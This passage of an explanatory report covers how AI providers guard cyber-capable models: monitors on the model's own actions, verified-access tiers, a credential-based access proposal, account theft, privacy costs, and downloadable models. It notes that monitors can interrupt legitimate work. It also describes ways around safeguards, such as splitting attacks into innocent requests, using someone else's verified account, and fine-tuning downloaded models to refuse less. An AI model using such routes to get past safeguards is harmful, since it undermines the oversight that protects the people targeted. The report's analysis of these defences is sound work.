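Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, and in some cases longer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the stated aims are to catch new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false alarms. Keeping the data could therefore mean fewer requests blocked by mistake, but users have to accept more monitoring.

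OpenAI also monitors Astra's own actions, in case the model does something the user has not authorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long agent tasks.

### Verified access

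Verified access loosens restrictions for users whose identity or organisation the provider has checked. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table combines both companies' published rules.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis, with fewer refusals on some models |
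| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Penetration testing and exploit development, with access to specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

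Neither company removes all its safeguards for verified users. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose. OpenAI's users have to turn Daybreak on before it has any effect, and they can still get refusals or blocks.

Verification often doesn't loosen the restrictions on the newest models. When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra on 1 September 2026, it said a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Blue users still face the standard restrictions on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models, although OpenAI says it is working on extending access to Astra. For now, a Blue user who wants fewer refusals has to choose a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

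Anthropic has a similar arrangement but gives its two versions different names. It says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical models with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, while approved users get Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic's cyber programme initially offered no access to Mythos 5.1, but all three tiers now include it.

Verification mainly helps by providing better evidence than a user's claim. In the earlier example, a claim of authorisation raised the share of legitimate users only from 95% to 95.8%. Suppose instead that 9,500 legitimate users and 500 attackers ask, and that 30% of the legitimate users and 1% of the attackers can pass an identity check. The verified group would contain 2,850 legitimate users and five attackers, so 99.8% of it would be legitimate. Even if ten times as many attackers passed, the share would still be 98.3%.

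But 6,650 legitimate users would remain outside the group. The calculation also treats every attacker as equally dangerous, but a single attacker with an unrestricted agent could do a great deal of harm.

### The access-control proposal

OpenAI and Anthropic approve users for broad types of work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a more detailed system that ties each category of answer to a particular credential. It would work in four steps:

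1. Experts divide a subject into categories according to risk.
2. The provider sets a requirement for each category, such as no check for basic knowledge, an identity check for moderate-risk material and a professional certificate for high-risk material.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies its category.
4. The system checks whether the user has the right credential. If not, it can refuse and explain which credential is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model continue but record the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

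Wybitul's examples come from biology. In a cybersecurity version, the website owner might get an explanation of login limits without any check, a detailed testing procedure after showing identification, and a working exploit only with a recognised testing qualification. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

The system is easiest to justify when the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Wybitul argues that this needn't reduce safety as long as the checks deter nearly all attackers. The checks must be that effective because an attacker who passes them gets material the model would otherwise have refused to provide.

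Using the system to restrict answers that are currently available to everyone is harder to justify, since every legitimate user then has to do extra work. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share could be larger for cybersecurity, because security overlaps with ordinary programming much more than pathogen research does with everyday questions. Kim and colleagues found that less than 1% of English chatbot prompts concerned security and privacy, but Anthropic's stricter filter also flagged routine coding, and a classifier used to trigger credential checks could make the same mistake.

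Wybitul also expects credentials to make it harder to split an attack into innocent-looking questions, because the system would refuse ambiguous questions by default. But the testers in the Trajectory Labs test used requests that Anthropic allows everyone to make, so a credential check on restricted material wouldn't have stopped them. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that people need for harmless work.

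The proposal remains untested. Wybitul considers three ways to sort the answers:

- A provider could train separate models with different knowledge. An unverified user couldn't extract what their model had never learned, but the provider might need to maintain dozens of versions.
- It could put sensitive knowledge in separate parts of one model and lock them for unverified users. This exists only in theory.
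- It could use external filters, which are already available. These are often less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can take advantage of the difference.

### Stolen accounts, privacy and exclusion

A credential identifies the owner of an account, who may not be the person using it. The amateur used a developer's copy of Claude, and if that developer had been verified, the amateur might have got the looser restrictions too.

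Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key that nobody can copy to another device. In its lowest tier, Anthropic limits how long API keys (codes that give software access to an account) can last, and plans to ban them from 15 December 2026. Its higher tiers already require organisations to turn them off. These measures should stop many password thefts, but they may not help if an attacker takes over a computer where the user is already signed in. They also don't stop an approved employee from misusing their account.

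The extra security can also lock out an account's rightful owner. OpenAI warns that users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may permanently lose their accounts. OpenAI also removed access from affected Daybreak Blue users after it found a technical problem in its verification process, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

Verification reduces privacy because it links users' sensitive questions to their real names. Anthropic asks individuals for government identification and may ask for a live selfie. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. Wybitul recognises the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse conversations without exposing individual users.

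Governments may also request the data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests. These requests show that a company can't fully control who eventually sees the data, even if it promises to use it only for safety. The figures cover all of OpenAI's users, so they don't show that verified security workers face a greater risk.

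Students and small firms may find the checks hardest to pass. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for a subscription and own a suitable security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic excludes users on its free plan. Individuals can't apply for either company's penetration-testing tiers, even if they work as independent testers. A student who wants to defend a practice network could apply for one of the lower tiers, but might need access through a university to learn to attack it.

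Anthropic has a route for small testing firms that lack the usual industry credentials. The firm must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with recognised qualifications, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. This is easier than getting a major accreditation, but it still excludes new firms and people who work alone. Applicants must also confirm that they use background checks and company-controlled devices, which cost more per person in a small firm. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays, and a tester with a short contract may not be able to wait.

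Nationality can also be a barrier to access. After Amazon's findings, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so on 12 June 2026 it suspended both models for everyone. It began restoring Mythos access to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Better identity checks might have kept the models available to Americans, but they would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else. Wybitul suggests manual approval for legitimate researchers who can't get a standard credential, although someone would have to review each case.

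### Models that users download

None of these provider-side layers apply when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. The requests never reach the developer, so it can't filter them, send them to a weaker model, require identification for each one, review the user's history or suspend the account. The developer may publish a filter with the model, but the user can choose not to install it.

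A downloadable model comes with its refusal training, but a user with the right skills can train it further so that it refuses less often, and the developer cannot reverse this. A company that hosts a downloadable model can add filters and account checks, but its customers can move to another host or run the model themselves. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people dependent on a host.

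Downloadable models also limit what a provider's safeguards can achieve. When Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's findings, Kimi K2.7, from a downloadable family of models, was among those that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise this, because it made the failure of its own safeguards look less serious. The result also covers only one set of flaws, and doesn't mean that Kimi can match Fable on harder tasks.

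Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for bypasses, based partly on how much the attacker gains over other available tools. In one of its examples, a bypass that revealed the serious Log4Shell software flaw before anyone knew about it would get a high rating, but the same bypass today would score zero because ordinary scanners can detect the flaw. As downloadable models improve, blocking a given request will therefore prevent less harm, while wrong blocks will still hinder legitimate users.

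To restrict a downloadable model, a developer would have to build the restriction into the model itself. In one approach, called unlearning, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge after training. Wybitul points out that they struggle to define what to remove and to remove it without damaging the model's other abilities, and that many methods only hide the knowledge. Even successful unlearning would take the knowledge away from defenders who need it as well as from attackers.
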